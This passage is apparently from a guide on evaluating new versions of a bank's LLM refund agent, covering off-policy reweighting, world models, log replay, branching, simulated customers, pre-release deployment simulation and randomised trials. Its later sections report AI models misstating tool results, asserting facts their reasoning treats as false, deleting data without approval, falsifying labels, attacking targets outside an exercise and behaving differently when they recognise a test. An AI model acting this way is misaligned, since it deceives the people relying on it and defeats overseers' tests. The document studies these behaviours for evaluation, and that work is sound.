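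Real probabilities are also hard to get. To compute a weight, the analyst needs the probability that each version would have written the logged text, even if the other version wrote it. Landesberg and Narayan report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't provide these probabilities for their chat models, and that only one of the open-model hosting services they found did so reliably. If the old agent always picked its most probable token, it had only one possible response to each request, so the logs contain no information about any other.

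The bank could instead define actions by their meaning, so that every letter granting a refund counts as "refund". This restores the overlap, but assumes that the wording doesn't affect the outcome. Someone must also decide what each text means, which can depend on context. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a text game in which "2" means hiding from a bear in one scene and facing a lion in another.

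The probability of "refund" is then the total probability of every text with that meaning, which nobody can add up. The bank can estimate it by running each version many times on the same request and counting the refunds, provided the vendor still offers the old version. But an action with a 1% chance will appear only about once in 100 runs, so the largest weights, which belong to actions the old version rarely took, will be the least accurate.

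### A limit on precision

Landesberg and Narayan also derived a limit on what reweighted logs can achieve, called the coverage-limited efficiency bound. Take a set of cases and responses typical of the new policy. Let α be the share of the new policy's responses that fall in this set, and β the share of the logged responses that do.

About βn of the *n* logged records are in the set, and they have to represent a share α of the new policy's behaviour. Their average weight is therefore α/β, and their mean squared weight is at least (α/β)². Since they make up a share β of the log, they add at least β × (α/β)², or α²/β, to the overall mean squared weight. Each weight also multiplies the noise in its record's outcome. Including that noise, dividing by *n* and taking the square root gives

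standard error ≥ [σ × α / √(βn)] × √(1 + χ²)

Here σ is the smallest value, across the set, of the outcome's standard deviation for a given case and response. χ² measures how uneven the weights are within the set and is zero if they are all equal.

Suppose the bank has 10,000 logged letters, σ is 0.4, α is 0.9 and the weights within the set are equal. The standard error is at least 0.4 percentage points if 90% of the logged letters are typical of the new version, at least 3.6 points if 1% are, and at least 36 points if only one letter is.

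An analyst can get below the bound by shrinking large weights, but this biases the estimate. The bound is zero if the case and the response fully determine the outcome, so it matters most for outcomes such as complaints, which also depend on other things.

### What happened with real responses

Landesberg and Narayan tested these estimators on the five policies from their test of a cheap judge. They ranked all five using a log that contained only the original Llama model's responses. They tried both raw weights and "stabilised" weights, which they smoothed according to the judge's score and rescaled to average 1. All the methods in this table use calibrated judge scores.

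| Method | Pairs of policies in the right order | Best policy identified |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 20% |
| Logs, self-normalised weights | 38% | 9% |
| Logs, stabilised weights | 47% | 19% |
| Fresh outputs and logs, doubly robust, raw weights | 78% | 46% |
| Fresh outputs and logs, doubly robust, stabilised weights | 94% | 88% |
| Fresh outputs only | 94% | 90% |

Estimates from the logs alone were no better than guessing. Adding the logs to fresh outputs made the estimates much worse with raw weights and did not improve them with stabilised weights.

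Stabilisation made the effective sample size look healthy, raising it from 0.6% of the records to 95% for the version with a different prompt. But at 95%, the weights vary around 1 with a standard deviation of only about 0.22. Weighting the records almost equally gives roughly the old policy's average, whichever new policy the analyst is evaluating. This probably explains much of the poor ranking. If most of the policies had similar true averages, it would also explain why the typical error was only 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1, about the same as with fresh outputs.

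A high effective sample size can be misleading even without stabilisation. Suppose the old agent always paid refunds in full, and the new one would give half of its customers a partial refund. Every logged case then has a weight of 0.5. Because the weights are equal, the effective sample size is 100%, yet the log contains no partial refunds. The average weight should be close to 1, so an average of 0.5 shows that something is wrong, but self-normalising rescales the weights to average 1 and removes that evidence.

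Landesberg and Narayan therefore also measure coverage, the share of logged responses that are typical of the new policy. They define the range of typical responses so that it contains 90% of the new policy's own responses, and they advise against relying on logs if coverage is below 70%. Only the identical copy of the original model was above that threshold, at 80%. Coverage was 49% for the different prompt, 26% for the unhelpful model and 19% for the larger model.

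They attribute the failure partly to this low coverage, but judging by their figures, uneven weights seem to have mattered more. In the bound, coverage of 19% to 49% multiplies the standard error by only 1.3 to 2.1, while they report total factors of 24 to 61. The rest must come from uneven weights within the typical set.

The weights were also inaccurate. Since the copy used the same model and prompt as the original, every weight should have been 1, but the raw effective sample size was only 26%. Landesberg and Narayan acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of inaccurate probabilities from that of poor overlap. Either way, a bank that can run the new version on old requests and grade the results should do that instead of reweighting. Rerunning works for single responses, but an agent's later steps depend on how customers and systems react to its earlier ones.

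### Learning a model of the environment

One way to supply those reactions is to train a world model, a program that predicts what an agent will observe after each action. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, trained one on 256 to 744 logged trajectories per task. The evaluation works as follows:

1. The simulation starts from a first observation in the logs.
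2. The new agent chooses an action.
3. The world model generates the next observation as a short list of numbers, and an adapter converts these into a form the agent can read.
4. Other parts of the model predict the reward and whether the task has ended. If it hasn't, the agent acts again.
5. The analyst averages the predicted rewards over many simulated runs.

The method uses no weights, so nothing multiplies across the steps, though prediction errors can still accumulate. Liu and colleagues tested it on four benchmarks, covering question answering, simple science experiments, household tasks and online shopping. The probability ratios between the old and new agents spanned 16 to 30 orders of magnitude, far too wide a range for importance sampling.

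The measure of success was rank correlation, which is 1 if the estimated order is right and −1 if it is reversed. The world model averaged 0.82 over six comparisons, compared with 0.48 for self-normalised weighting and −0.61 for importance sampling.

These comparisons were easier than they sound. In five of the six, the policies were versions of one agent with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of its actions replaced by random ones, and more random actions almost always made the agent worse. Based on the published success rates, ranking the versions from least to most random, without using the logs, would have averaged about 0.93 in those five comparisons, while the world model averaged 0.82. The sixth comparison pooled two agents, again with different amounts of randomness. The study therefore doesn't show that the method can identify the better of two competent versions of an agent, which is what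 the bank needs.

The estimated success rates were also far from the true ones. In one of the household comparisons, the world model predicted a score of 0.78 for an agent that acted entirely at random, but that agent failed all 72 of its real attempts. For the same agent without random actions, the model predicted 0.79, and the true rate was 0.25. The training data contained five copies of each successful trajectory, which may partly explain the errors.

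The method also has a theoretical problem. It steers the simulated observations towards ones that suit the new agent, but a real environment responds to an action the same way regardless of who takes it. Liu and colleagues offer a proof that this steering gives the exact answer under ideal conditions, but the proof drops the old policy's action probabilities from a formula. That is valid only in special cases, such as when the old policy always chose evenly among the same number of actions. They give no bound on the overall error. The adapter also needs access to the new agent's internals, which a bank using a commercial model wouldn't have.

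### Matching responses by meaning

Optimal transport compares responses by meaning instead of using their probabilities. Xiang and colleagues use it to correct a judge when people have graded only an older model's responses. A separate program converts each response into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings are close together. The method then weights the old responses to minimize their total distance from the new ones.

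In its basic form, this amounts to matching each new response to the nearest graded old one. An old response's weight *w* is the share of new responses matched to it. If a graded letter is the nearest match for 50 of 10,000 new letters, its weight is 0.5%. The estimate is

judge's mean on the new responses + sum of w × (human grade − judge's grade)

which is the doubly robust formula with matching weights in place of probability ratios.

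Xiang and colleagues simulated responses as numbers, drawing 1,000 graded old responses from one distribution and 2,000 ungraded new ones from another that overlapped it. As the distributions moved apart, most probability ratios fell close to zero and the usual doubly robust correction almost vanished, but the matching weights kept the correction working. Xiang and colleagues also report better results than existing methods on real evaluation tasks.

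The method needs no access to the model's internals, so a bank could use it with a commercial model. But it assumes that the judge makes similar errors on responses with similar embeddings. Liu and colleagues point out that two texts that differ only in a negation can have similar embeddings. The method might therefore match "We will refund the charge" with "We will not refund the charge", even though one is right and the other wrong. There is also always a nearest old response, however distant, so the method produces an estimate even when nothing in the log resembles the new responses. A bank should check the distances before trusting the result.

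It also solves a narrower problem than the bank's. It needs fresh responses from the new model and transfers human grades of individual responses. It can't predict what a customer would have done after a different decision.

### Where old logs are enough

Landesberg and Narayan suggest that reweighting may still work for short outputs, very small policy changes and choices among tools. In their simulation, importance sampling had a small error for the shortest texts, and its error stayed closer to that of fresh text when the policy change was small. Among the real responses, the only case of a small change was the identical copy. The formulas also support their view, because the old policy will have tried most actions if there are few to choose from, and a small policy change keeps the weights near 1.

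This method suits one of the refund agent's decisions, which is whether to refund, refuse, ask for evidence or pass the case to staff. For claims where the bank's rules allow all four actions, the bank's own software could choose among them at random, with an 85% probability for the agent's recommendation and 5% for each alternative. It would log the permitted actions, their probabilities and the action it chose. The bank wouldn't need the probabilities that the vendor withholds, because its own software would make the random choice.

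Suppose a new version would recommend the same action as the old one in 90% of these cases. The mean squared weight is 0.9 / 0.85 + 0.1 / 0.05, or about 3.1, so 10,000 logged cases give about as much precision as 3,300 cases handled by the new version. If 80% of cases turn out well whichever action the software takes, the self-normalised estimate has a 95% margin of about 1.4 percentage points. But only about 50 records show the new version's choice in cases where the two versions disagree, which is enough to detect only a large difference between them.

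This works because the weight has one factor instead of fifty. The new version must therefore differ only in this decision. If it also words its letters differently, the estimate is valid only if the wording doesn't affect the result.

Randomisation gives 15% of these customers an action that the agent didn't recommend, so the bank should limit it to claims where every permitted action is acceptable. The results will then apply only to claims of that kind.

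The bank can also backtest the estimator by using the first version's logs to estimate the second version's success rate, then comparing that estimate with the rate observed when the second version was in use. If the two differ by more than the margin of error, the bank shouldn't use the estimator to choose the third version.

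## Re-running and simulating the agent's situations

Instead of reweighting what the old version did, the bank can put the new version into the same situations and see what it does. There are three ways to do this:

- Log replay. The bank substitutes the new version's output at one step of an old record and keeps the rest of the record as it was.
- Branching. The bank restores its systems to a recorded moment, hands control to the new version and lets it continue live.
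- Simulation. Programs play the customer, the tools or both, and respond to whatever the new version does.

Log replay requires the fewest resources. It works for single replies and small trades, but not for an agent whose later steps depend on its earlier ones. Suppose the old version refunded a charge at once and the new version asks for a receipt first. The log contains no receipt and no answer from the customer, so the rest of the log records a conversation the new version would not have had.

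### How quickly a log stops applying

*The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) measured this effect in software agents that switch models partway through a task. Firms do this to save money, using a router, which is a program that sends easy steps to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model. Developers usually test routers on logged outputs, which assumes that switching models at one step would not have changed the rest of the log.

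The experiment used two small open models, with 4 and 14 billion parameters, on bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Verified. It had four steps:

1. One model works on a task until it finishes or reaches a limit of 50 steps.
2. At points 30% and 70% of the way through that run, a program starts a fresh copy of the environment and repeats the recorded actions up to that point.
3. The other model receives the message history and continues live to the end.
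4. In a control run, the original model continues from the same point instead.

The control runs are needed because a model may act differently on a second run anyway. In about 900 runs, Gonuguntla measured how many of the remaining logged steps came before the first command that differed from the log. After that command, log replay would score the agent in a state that never arose.

| Switch | Point in the run | Logged steps still valid after the switch | Same, with no switch |
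|---|---|---|---|
| Small model to large | 30% | 3.2% | 27.3% |
| Small model to large | 70% | 34.4% | 62.7% |
| Large model to small | 30% | 8.0% | 73.8% |
| Large model to small | 70% | 39.4% | 85.8% |

After an early switch, about three quarters of the runs departed from the log at the first action. The measure is strict, because even a harmless rewording of a command invalidates every later step. But the same rule applied to the control runs, which matched the log for much longer.

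Gonuguntla also used the logs to predict whether each switched run would solve its task. Each prediction was the second model's result when it did the whole task alone. These predictions were right 97% to 100% of the time, but only because almost every run failed. The prediction was wrong in all five cases where either the predicted or the actual result was a success. Always predicting failure would have been right in two of the five.

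Five cases, from at most four tasks, are too few to estimate an error rate. The models solved only 0% to 3% of tasks, and the study covered one benchmark and one agent design. The study doesn't show that log replay would rank two routers wrongly, and stronger models might agree on more of their steps. The evidence that logs quickly stop applying is better, because it comes from hundreds of runs and doesn't depend on the agent succeeding.

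### Differences between identical runs

A second problem, seen in the control runs, is that a model may not reproduce its own log. Gonuguntla set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each word, to zero. Each model should then have always picked the most probable word and so repeated itself exactly. Yet the smaller model departed from its log in 90% to 96% of control runs, and the larger one in about half.

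The software that runs a model can cause such differences, for example by processing several requests together, which slightly changes how numbers are rounded. The two models also used different methods of compression, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the model from that of the method. The final result didn't change in any of the 359 control runs, but nearly every run failed, so a change was unlikely anyway.

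A bank that re-runs old requests through a new version should therefore re-run them through the old version too. Suppose the new version decides 15% of the requests differently from the logged decisions. If the old version also decides 12% differently, most of the apparent change may be ordinary variation between runs.

### Testing a single action

Branching can also show whether changing one action would have prevented a failure, which records from live use rarely reveal. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, test this in a simulated back office of an online shop, where an agent reads policies, issues refunds, cancels orders and emails customers. When the agent fails a task, another model reads the whole run and proposes one replacement action at one step. A program restores the state before that step, carries out the replacement and lets the original agent finish on its own, five times.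 It then does the same with the agent's original action, as a placebo. The score is

effect = success rate after the replacement − success rate after the original action

The placebo is needed because agents sometimes succeed on a second try without help. When Canale and Soulis restarted failed runs at random steps and changed nothing, the agents succeeded 27.7% of the time.

In one failed run, the agent had paid the right refunds but had not sent the customer a complete email. Nine of 13 models proposed a better email at step 43. With seven of those emails, the agent succeeded in all five runs, compared with one in five after the original email, an effect of 80 percentage points. Another model proposed a larger refund at step 42, and the agent failed all five times. Repeating the original refund as a placebo led to success in three of five runs, so the larger refund had an effect of −60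 percentage points. Without the placebo, the larger refund would have seemed to make no difference, because the original run had also failed.

Across 62 failures, the best model's replacements raised the success rate by 51 percentage points (95% interval, 40 to 63). None of the differences between the 13 models was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Most of the failures came from one small agent, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other agents.

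If replacing a step fixes the result, that step wasn't necessarily the original mistake. If the agent skipped the refund policy at step 5 and paid the wrong amount at step 40, correcting either step could fix the result. A model that can diagnose a failure afterwards may also be less able to prevent it. Canale and Soulis let some models watch the same runs live and replace one irreversible action before it took effect. GPT-6.1 Sol's effect fell from 45 points when it diagnosed failures afterwards to 31 when it intervened live, though three other models did about equally well in both roles.

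Testing every action in this way takes many extra runs. Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, predict the effect of every action and test only a random subset. They correct the prediction for each tested action by adding its measured error divided by the chance of a test, the same weighting that corrects for reviewing only some of an agent's cases. Suppose a lookup has a predicted effect of 0.1 and a 0.2 chance of being tested. If the agent succeeds with the lookup and fails without it, the measured effect is 1, so the error is 0.9 and the corrected estimate is 0.1 + 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.6. No single action can have an effect that large, but the errors cancel out over many actions. On 2,000 decisions whose true effects Meng and colleagues could calculate, the correction reduced the typical error from 0.116 to 0.067.

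### What a bank can restore

Branching works only if the bank can restore everything that affects the rest of the run:

- the records and files that the agent can read or change
- the agent's message history and stored notes
- the date, and the versions of the tools
- hidden state inside the tools, such as counters or the search index in use

Canale and Soulis check the restored state by repeating every recorded action and confirming that each result matches the log byte for byte. Gonuguntla compared only the status codes that commands returned. All but one of 11,702 matched, though this check could miss a command that ran normally and produced different output.

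The agent in the simulated shop can't undo refunds, cancellations, emails or stock changes, but the program running the simulation can, because the whole shop is one data structure. A real bank can restore a copy of its own database, but it can't take back a payment that another bank has received or an email that a customer has read. It can run a new version of the agent on the copy with real payments and messages blocked, but it won't know how the customer would have answered the new version's question, so a person or a program has to play the customer.

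### Simulated customers

In τ-bench, the set of tests for an online shop and an airline, a language model plays the customer. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the same customers in the same 165 tasks. The agent, which ran on GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models among the 31 simulated customers, and 77.8% of the time with the easiest one.

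Simulated customers were more likely than real ones to give all the details at once and to stay calm when the agent made mistakes. When GPT-4o played the customer, only 1% of its messages were short and 49% were polite, compared with 29% and 15% of people's messages. An agent that handles simulated customers well may therefore struggle with real ones.

The choice of simulator also affects the score. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) kept the agent the same and changed only the model that simulated the customer. The agent's success rate differed by nearly 9 points depending on which of two versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet played the customer, a gap that could easily exceed the real difference between two versions of an agent.

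Simulated customers can inflate some agents' scores more than others', which can reverse their ranking. Suppose version A of an agent succeeds with 95% of customers who give full details and 50% of those who don't. Version B asks better questions and succeeds with 88% and 75%. If 90% of simulated customers give full details but only 40% of real customers do, A leads B by 90.5% to 86.7% in simulation but trails by 68% to 80.2% with real customers.

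Making simulated customers more realistic is difficult, and a lower success rate for the assistant does not prove that a simulator is realistic. Some developers train models on real conversations to imitate users. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, cites research in which such a model lowered assistants' apparent performance by exposing weaknesses that cooperative simulators had hidden. Zhou and colleagues also saw lower success rates with four specialised models, but they attribute this to the models' poor grasp of their roles. One sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent.

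Instructions may not be enough to make a simulator behave like real people either. In a small experiment, Zhou and colleagues told a simulator to behave more like the people in their study. Some behaviors improved, but its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on their 100-point index.

Existing checks on simulators can also miss serious faults. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) altered a simulated user to give one agent more favourable feedback. This changed the agents' scores and ranks, but none of four sets of checks detected it.

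Zhou and colleagues recommend testing agents widely with simulators, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the agents rank in the same order. This is a sensible compromise, although people playing customers may be more patient than customers whose own money is at stake.

### Forecasting a model's behaviour before release

A developer can avoid simulating the customer by testing only the next reply in a real conversation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this:

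1. The team takes a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, from users who allow such use, and removes identifying information.
2. It cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages, and the new model writes the next reply.
3. A language model grades the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The rate of each kind is the forecast.
4. After release, the team applies the same grader to real conversations with the new model and compares the rates.

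This is close to a backtest because it has a stated prediction, an observed outcome and a fixed scoring rule. But the outcome is a grader's verdict on the reply, not the reply's effect on the user. If the grader overlooks some misbehaviour before and after release, the forecast will still look accurate.

The team fixed its forecasts for GPT-5.4 after the model's release but before looking at the results. These were some of the rates per 100,000 replies.

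| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Stating facts that its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
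| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Some forecasts were very close, but the last was too low by a factor of 21. Over three releases, disallowed content rose or fell by at least a factor of 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, while OpenAI's usual tests with difficult prompts predicted seven correctly.

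However, assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 worked about as well overall. The simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. Among the behaviours whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, it was more accurate for 8 out of 11. This suggests that the simulation can detect real changes, but assuming no change is bound to do badly on those behaviours, and nobody knows in advance which they will be.

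To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues also re-ran GPT-5.4 on its own conversations, much as Gonuguntla used control runs. Most of the largest errors remained, so they came from differences between the test setup and the live service, not from changes in what users asked. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI has since fixed the difference the team considers the main cause.

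Outside evaluators usually can't see a company's conversations. Using public conversations from 2023 and 2024 instead raised the average error from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

Agents are harder to test in this way because an unreleased model shouldn't act on live systems. For coding agents, Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools. They gave it the original run, the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool results and read-only access to network services. They then showed a judge a real run and a simulated one and asked which was real. When the model had all these aids, the judge picked the simulated run 49.5% of the time, close to chance. Without them, the judge picked it only 11.6% of the time.

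OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation of this kind on 54,218 of the company's internal coding tasks. A monitor flagged severe misbehaviour, such as deleting data without approval, in 34 runs by Astra and 73 by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That difference is too large to be chance, but some of it may arise because the monitor relied partly on the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning is less likely than Sol's to reveal misbehaviour.

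The bank could use the same method to see what a new version of its refund agent would do next from a given point in each of last month's conversations. This would show how often the new version breaks a rule at that point, but not how customers would respond.

### Models that recognise a test

A test predicts how an agent will behave in real use only if the agent behaves the same way in both, and models can often tell a test from real use. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own runs as tests or real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of runs from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. Obvious clues included exam-style questions and requests for a file called `solution.py`.

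A model may recognise a test without behaving differently in it. The evidence that recognition changes behaviour comes largely from models' written reasoning. In one example from OpenAI, a model taking a test reasoned about which answer would earn the highest reward. But a model might have given the same answer without such reasoning, so these examples don't show how large the effect is.

A model can look safer than it is if it recognises that it is being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of one simulated task, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But across Apollo's tests, Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it was being tested in 41% of samples at one high effort setting and 51% at the maximum. Apollo therefore concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

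Recognizing a simulation can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra hacking exercises in which other models simulated the internet. Astra attacked software projects outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. In its reasoning, Astra often considered that the setting might be fake. If it attacks only targets that it correctly believes are simulated, the test overstates the danger in real use, but the institute has not yet established whether it does.

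Realistic inputs reduce the problem. When Williams and colleagues ran simulations with real conversations, GPT-5.2 showed signs of recognising a test at rates within a factor of 2.6 of those in live use. In traditional alignment tests, its reasoning mentioned being tested at least 67 times as often as in live use.

Simulated coding tasks were less convincing. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original runs, which came from several models. Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol when OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed such awareness. Test awareness is therefore less likely to explain the difference, but a model can recognise a test without its reasoning showing this.

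The bank should therefore build its tests from past requests and keep their spelling mistakes, missing details and irrelevant remarks. It should replace customers' names and account numbers with plausible ones, because a name like "Test User" reveals that the request is a test. It can also present the same claims in an obviously artificial form and check whether the agent's decisions differ more between the two forms than between identical runs.

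## Randomised comparison in live use

A simulation can show what a new version of the refund agent would do, but not how real customers would respond. To find out, the bank has to let the new version act for some customers and compare them with others. If the bank chooses those customers at random, outcomes analysis works again, because the bank no longer needs to know the right answer in any single case.

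Suppose the bank's software tosses a fair coin for each request and sends it either to the agent or to staff. Six months later, the bank counts the upheld complaints in each group. The quantity it wants is

effect = E[Y(agent)] − E[Y(staff)]

and the difference between the two groups' complaint rates estimates it. The coin ignores everything about the customer, including things the bank never recorded. The customers who went to staff therefore show, on average, what would have happened to the agent's customers without the agent. If the rates are 1.0% for staff and 0.8% for the agent, the agent prevented a net two upheld complaints per 1,000 customers, give or take the margin of error. Nobody can say which two.

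Randomised comparison is Holland's "statistical solution" to the problem of the unseen outcome. It measures the effects of the agent's wording and mistakes as well as its decisions, and needs no rubric, judge or record of probabilities.

### Silent trials and staged release

Firms usually take smaller steps first. In a silent trial, also called a shadow trial, the system runs on live cases and the firm records its outputs, but nobody uses them.

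Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022), in *The silent trial*, describe a silent trial of a model that reads ultrasound images of infants' kidneys and predicts which children will need surgery. In development, the model gave a child's blocked kidney a higher score than a healthy one 90% of the time. On new patients in the trial, this fell to 50%, no better than chance. The main cause was the format of the image files. After the team fixed it and retrained the model, the model scored 91% in a second silent trial.

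A silent trial is in effect a backtest run forward in time, so the model can't have read the outcomes beforehand. It is well suited to testing predictions, and it would also show how often the refund agent crashes or breaks a rule. But because nobody acts on the outputs, it can't show what effect acting on them would have.

In a staged release, a growing share of users gets the system. Nubank, for example, gives a new version 1% to 5% of traffic. The system's actions now affect real customers, but the bank needs a fair comparison to measure that effect. If the agent starts with the simplest requests, or the bank compares this month with last month, the two groups of customers may differ in other ways. The first stage is a randomised trial if the bank picks the first 5% of users at random and compares them with everyone else over the same days.

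Such evidence is rare even in medicine. HealthDay (2026) reports a study that found evaluations of clinical effectiveness for only three of 1,357 AI medical devices authorised in the United States.

### A clinical assistant in Kenya

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Its AI Consult tool, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, checks clinicians' notes as they write them and shows a green, yellow or red signal. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 39,849 visits at 15 clinics.

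Penda randomly gave the tool to half of the clinicians in each clinic. For the other half it ran silently, so the researchers could count the alerts those clinicians would have seen. By the end, clinicians with the tool left a red alert unresolved in about 20% of visits, compared with 40% for the others.

Physicians who didn't know which clinicians had the tool then graded the notes from a random sample of visits. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% interval, 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%) among clinicians with the tool. The published figures imply that treatment errors occurred in about 49% of visits with the tool, compared with about 57% without it.

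Patients' own reports showed no clear difference between the groups. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up call.

The grades may have improved more clearly than the outcomes for several reasons. Most patients recover whatever the clinician does. Clinicians with the tool also wrote longer notes, which may have earned better grades without better care. Treatment errors appeared to fall by 13% when physicians graded the notes and by 22% when GPT-4.1 did. Korom and colleagues suggest that this difference may be because a language model had already checked the same notes during the visit. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

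The outcome measures were also flawed. Patients who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9% against 12.3%), perhaps because they got the medicine they wanted. A clinic that judged itself by repeat visits could therefore look better by overprescribing.

A second trial in the same network measured outcomes more carefully. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomised 103 clinicians and followed about 9,300 patients (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, such as a return visit with unresolved symptoms or an unplanned transfer to a hospital. Callers followed up without knowing which group each patient was in, and lost touch with only about 1% of patients.

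Experts again preferred the diagnoses and treatment plans of clinicians who had the tool. But treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of those whose clinicians didn't. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a 95% interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because the two groups came from different mixes of clinics. One clinic had 585 patients in the group without the tool and 90 in the group with it.

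The tool may therefore have helped a little or not at all. The trial also began four days after the earlier study ended, so some clinicians in its control group may already have learned from the tool. In either case, a bank whose graders prefer a new agent's letters shouldn't assume that complaints will fall.

### How many cases a trial needs

To compare two failure rates, p₁ and p₂, each group needs about

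n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

cases. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the systems are equally good. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. Both error rates are therefore known in advance, as in the Basel test.

To detect a fall in failures from 1% to 0.8%, the bank needs

7.85 × (0.0099 + 0.0079) / 0.002² ≈ 35,000

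cases in each group, or 70,000 in all. A fall from 1% to 0.5% would take only about 4,700 per group. These figures assume that the bank tests once, at the end. If it wants to check the results every day, it needs an anytime-valid test.

An uneven split takes longer. If only 5% of requests go to the new version, the bank needs about 330,000 requests in total, but only about 17,000 customers use the new version. The longer test may be worthwhile if the new version could do serious harm.

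The formula also assumes independent cases. When a trial randomises clinicians or staff, each person's cases resemble one another, so the sample must grow by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

where *m* is the number of cases per person and *r* is the correlation between outcomes of the same person's cases. With 100 cases each and a correlation of only 0.005, the design effect is about 1.5, and 35,000 cases per group become about 52,000.

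This explains why the second Kenyan trial was inconclusive. Agweyu and colleagues planned it to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%, with a design effect of 1.5. The fall they estimated from the results was about half that size, at about five failures per 1,000 patients. They would have needed about 16,000 patients per group to reliably detect a fall from 2% to 1.5%, but they had about 4,700.

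### Developers who misjudged their own speed

A trial is especially useful when the people who use a system can't judge its effect. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial with 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each task. Because they defined the tasks first, splitting work into smaller pieces or writing longer code with AI couldn't inflate the result.

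| Change in time when AI was allowed | |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast | 24% less |
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured | 19% more |

The 95% interval for the measured slowdown ran from 2% to 39%. The estimate adjusts for the forecast difficulty of each task, because the tasks randomly assigned to the AI group happened to be slightly harder. Without that adjustment, the slowdown was 34%.

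These figures are now dated, because the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet between February and June 2025. They were also working on large projects that they knew very well. The gap of about 39 points between what they believed and what was measured is more useful, because it shows how misleading a satisfaction survey can be. In Penda's survey, every clinician who had the tool and responded said that it improved care.

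In August 2025, METR began repeating the experiment with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). The ten developers from the first study took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

METR considers these results unreliable, mainly because developers increasingly refused to work without AI. Some declined to take part, though a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had withheld some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Others ran several agents at once and found it hard to say how long each task took.

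A trial can miss much of AI's benefit if developers withhold the tasks where it helps most. If AI halves the time for 30 of 100 one-hour tasks and makes no difference to the rest, it saves 15% of the total time. If developers withhold 20 of those 30 tasks, the trial measures a saving of about 6%. METR therefore thinks its estimates probably understate the speed-up. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) raised the overall speed-up estimate from 6% to 20% by adjusting for missing tasks and developers, using assumptions that deliberately favoured a large speed-up.

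METR is considering shorter and better-paid trials, fixed tasks, and randomising developers instead of tasks. Randomising developers would give them less reason to withhold particular tasks, but would make those who rely on AI even less likely to join.

The bank has an easier job because its software can randomly assign each request before customers or staff can influence the choice. Some customers assigned to the agent will still insist on speaking to a person. The bank should still count them in the agent's group, a rule called intention to treat. Dropping them would leave the agent with the more patient customers and make it look better than it is.

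### Effects that spill over between groups

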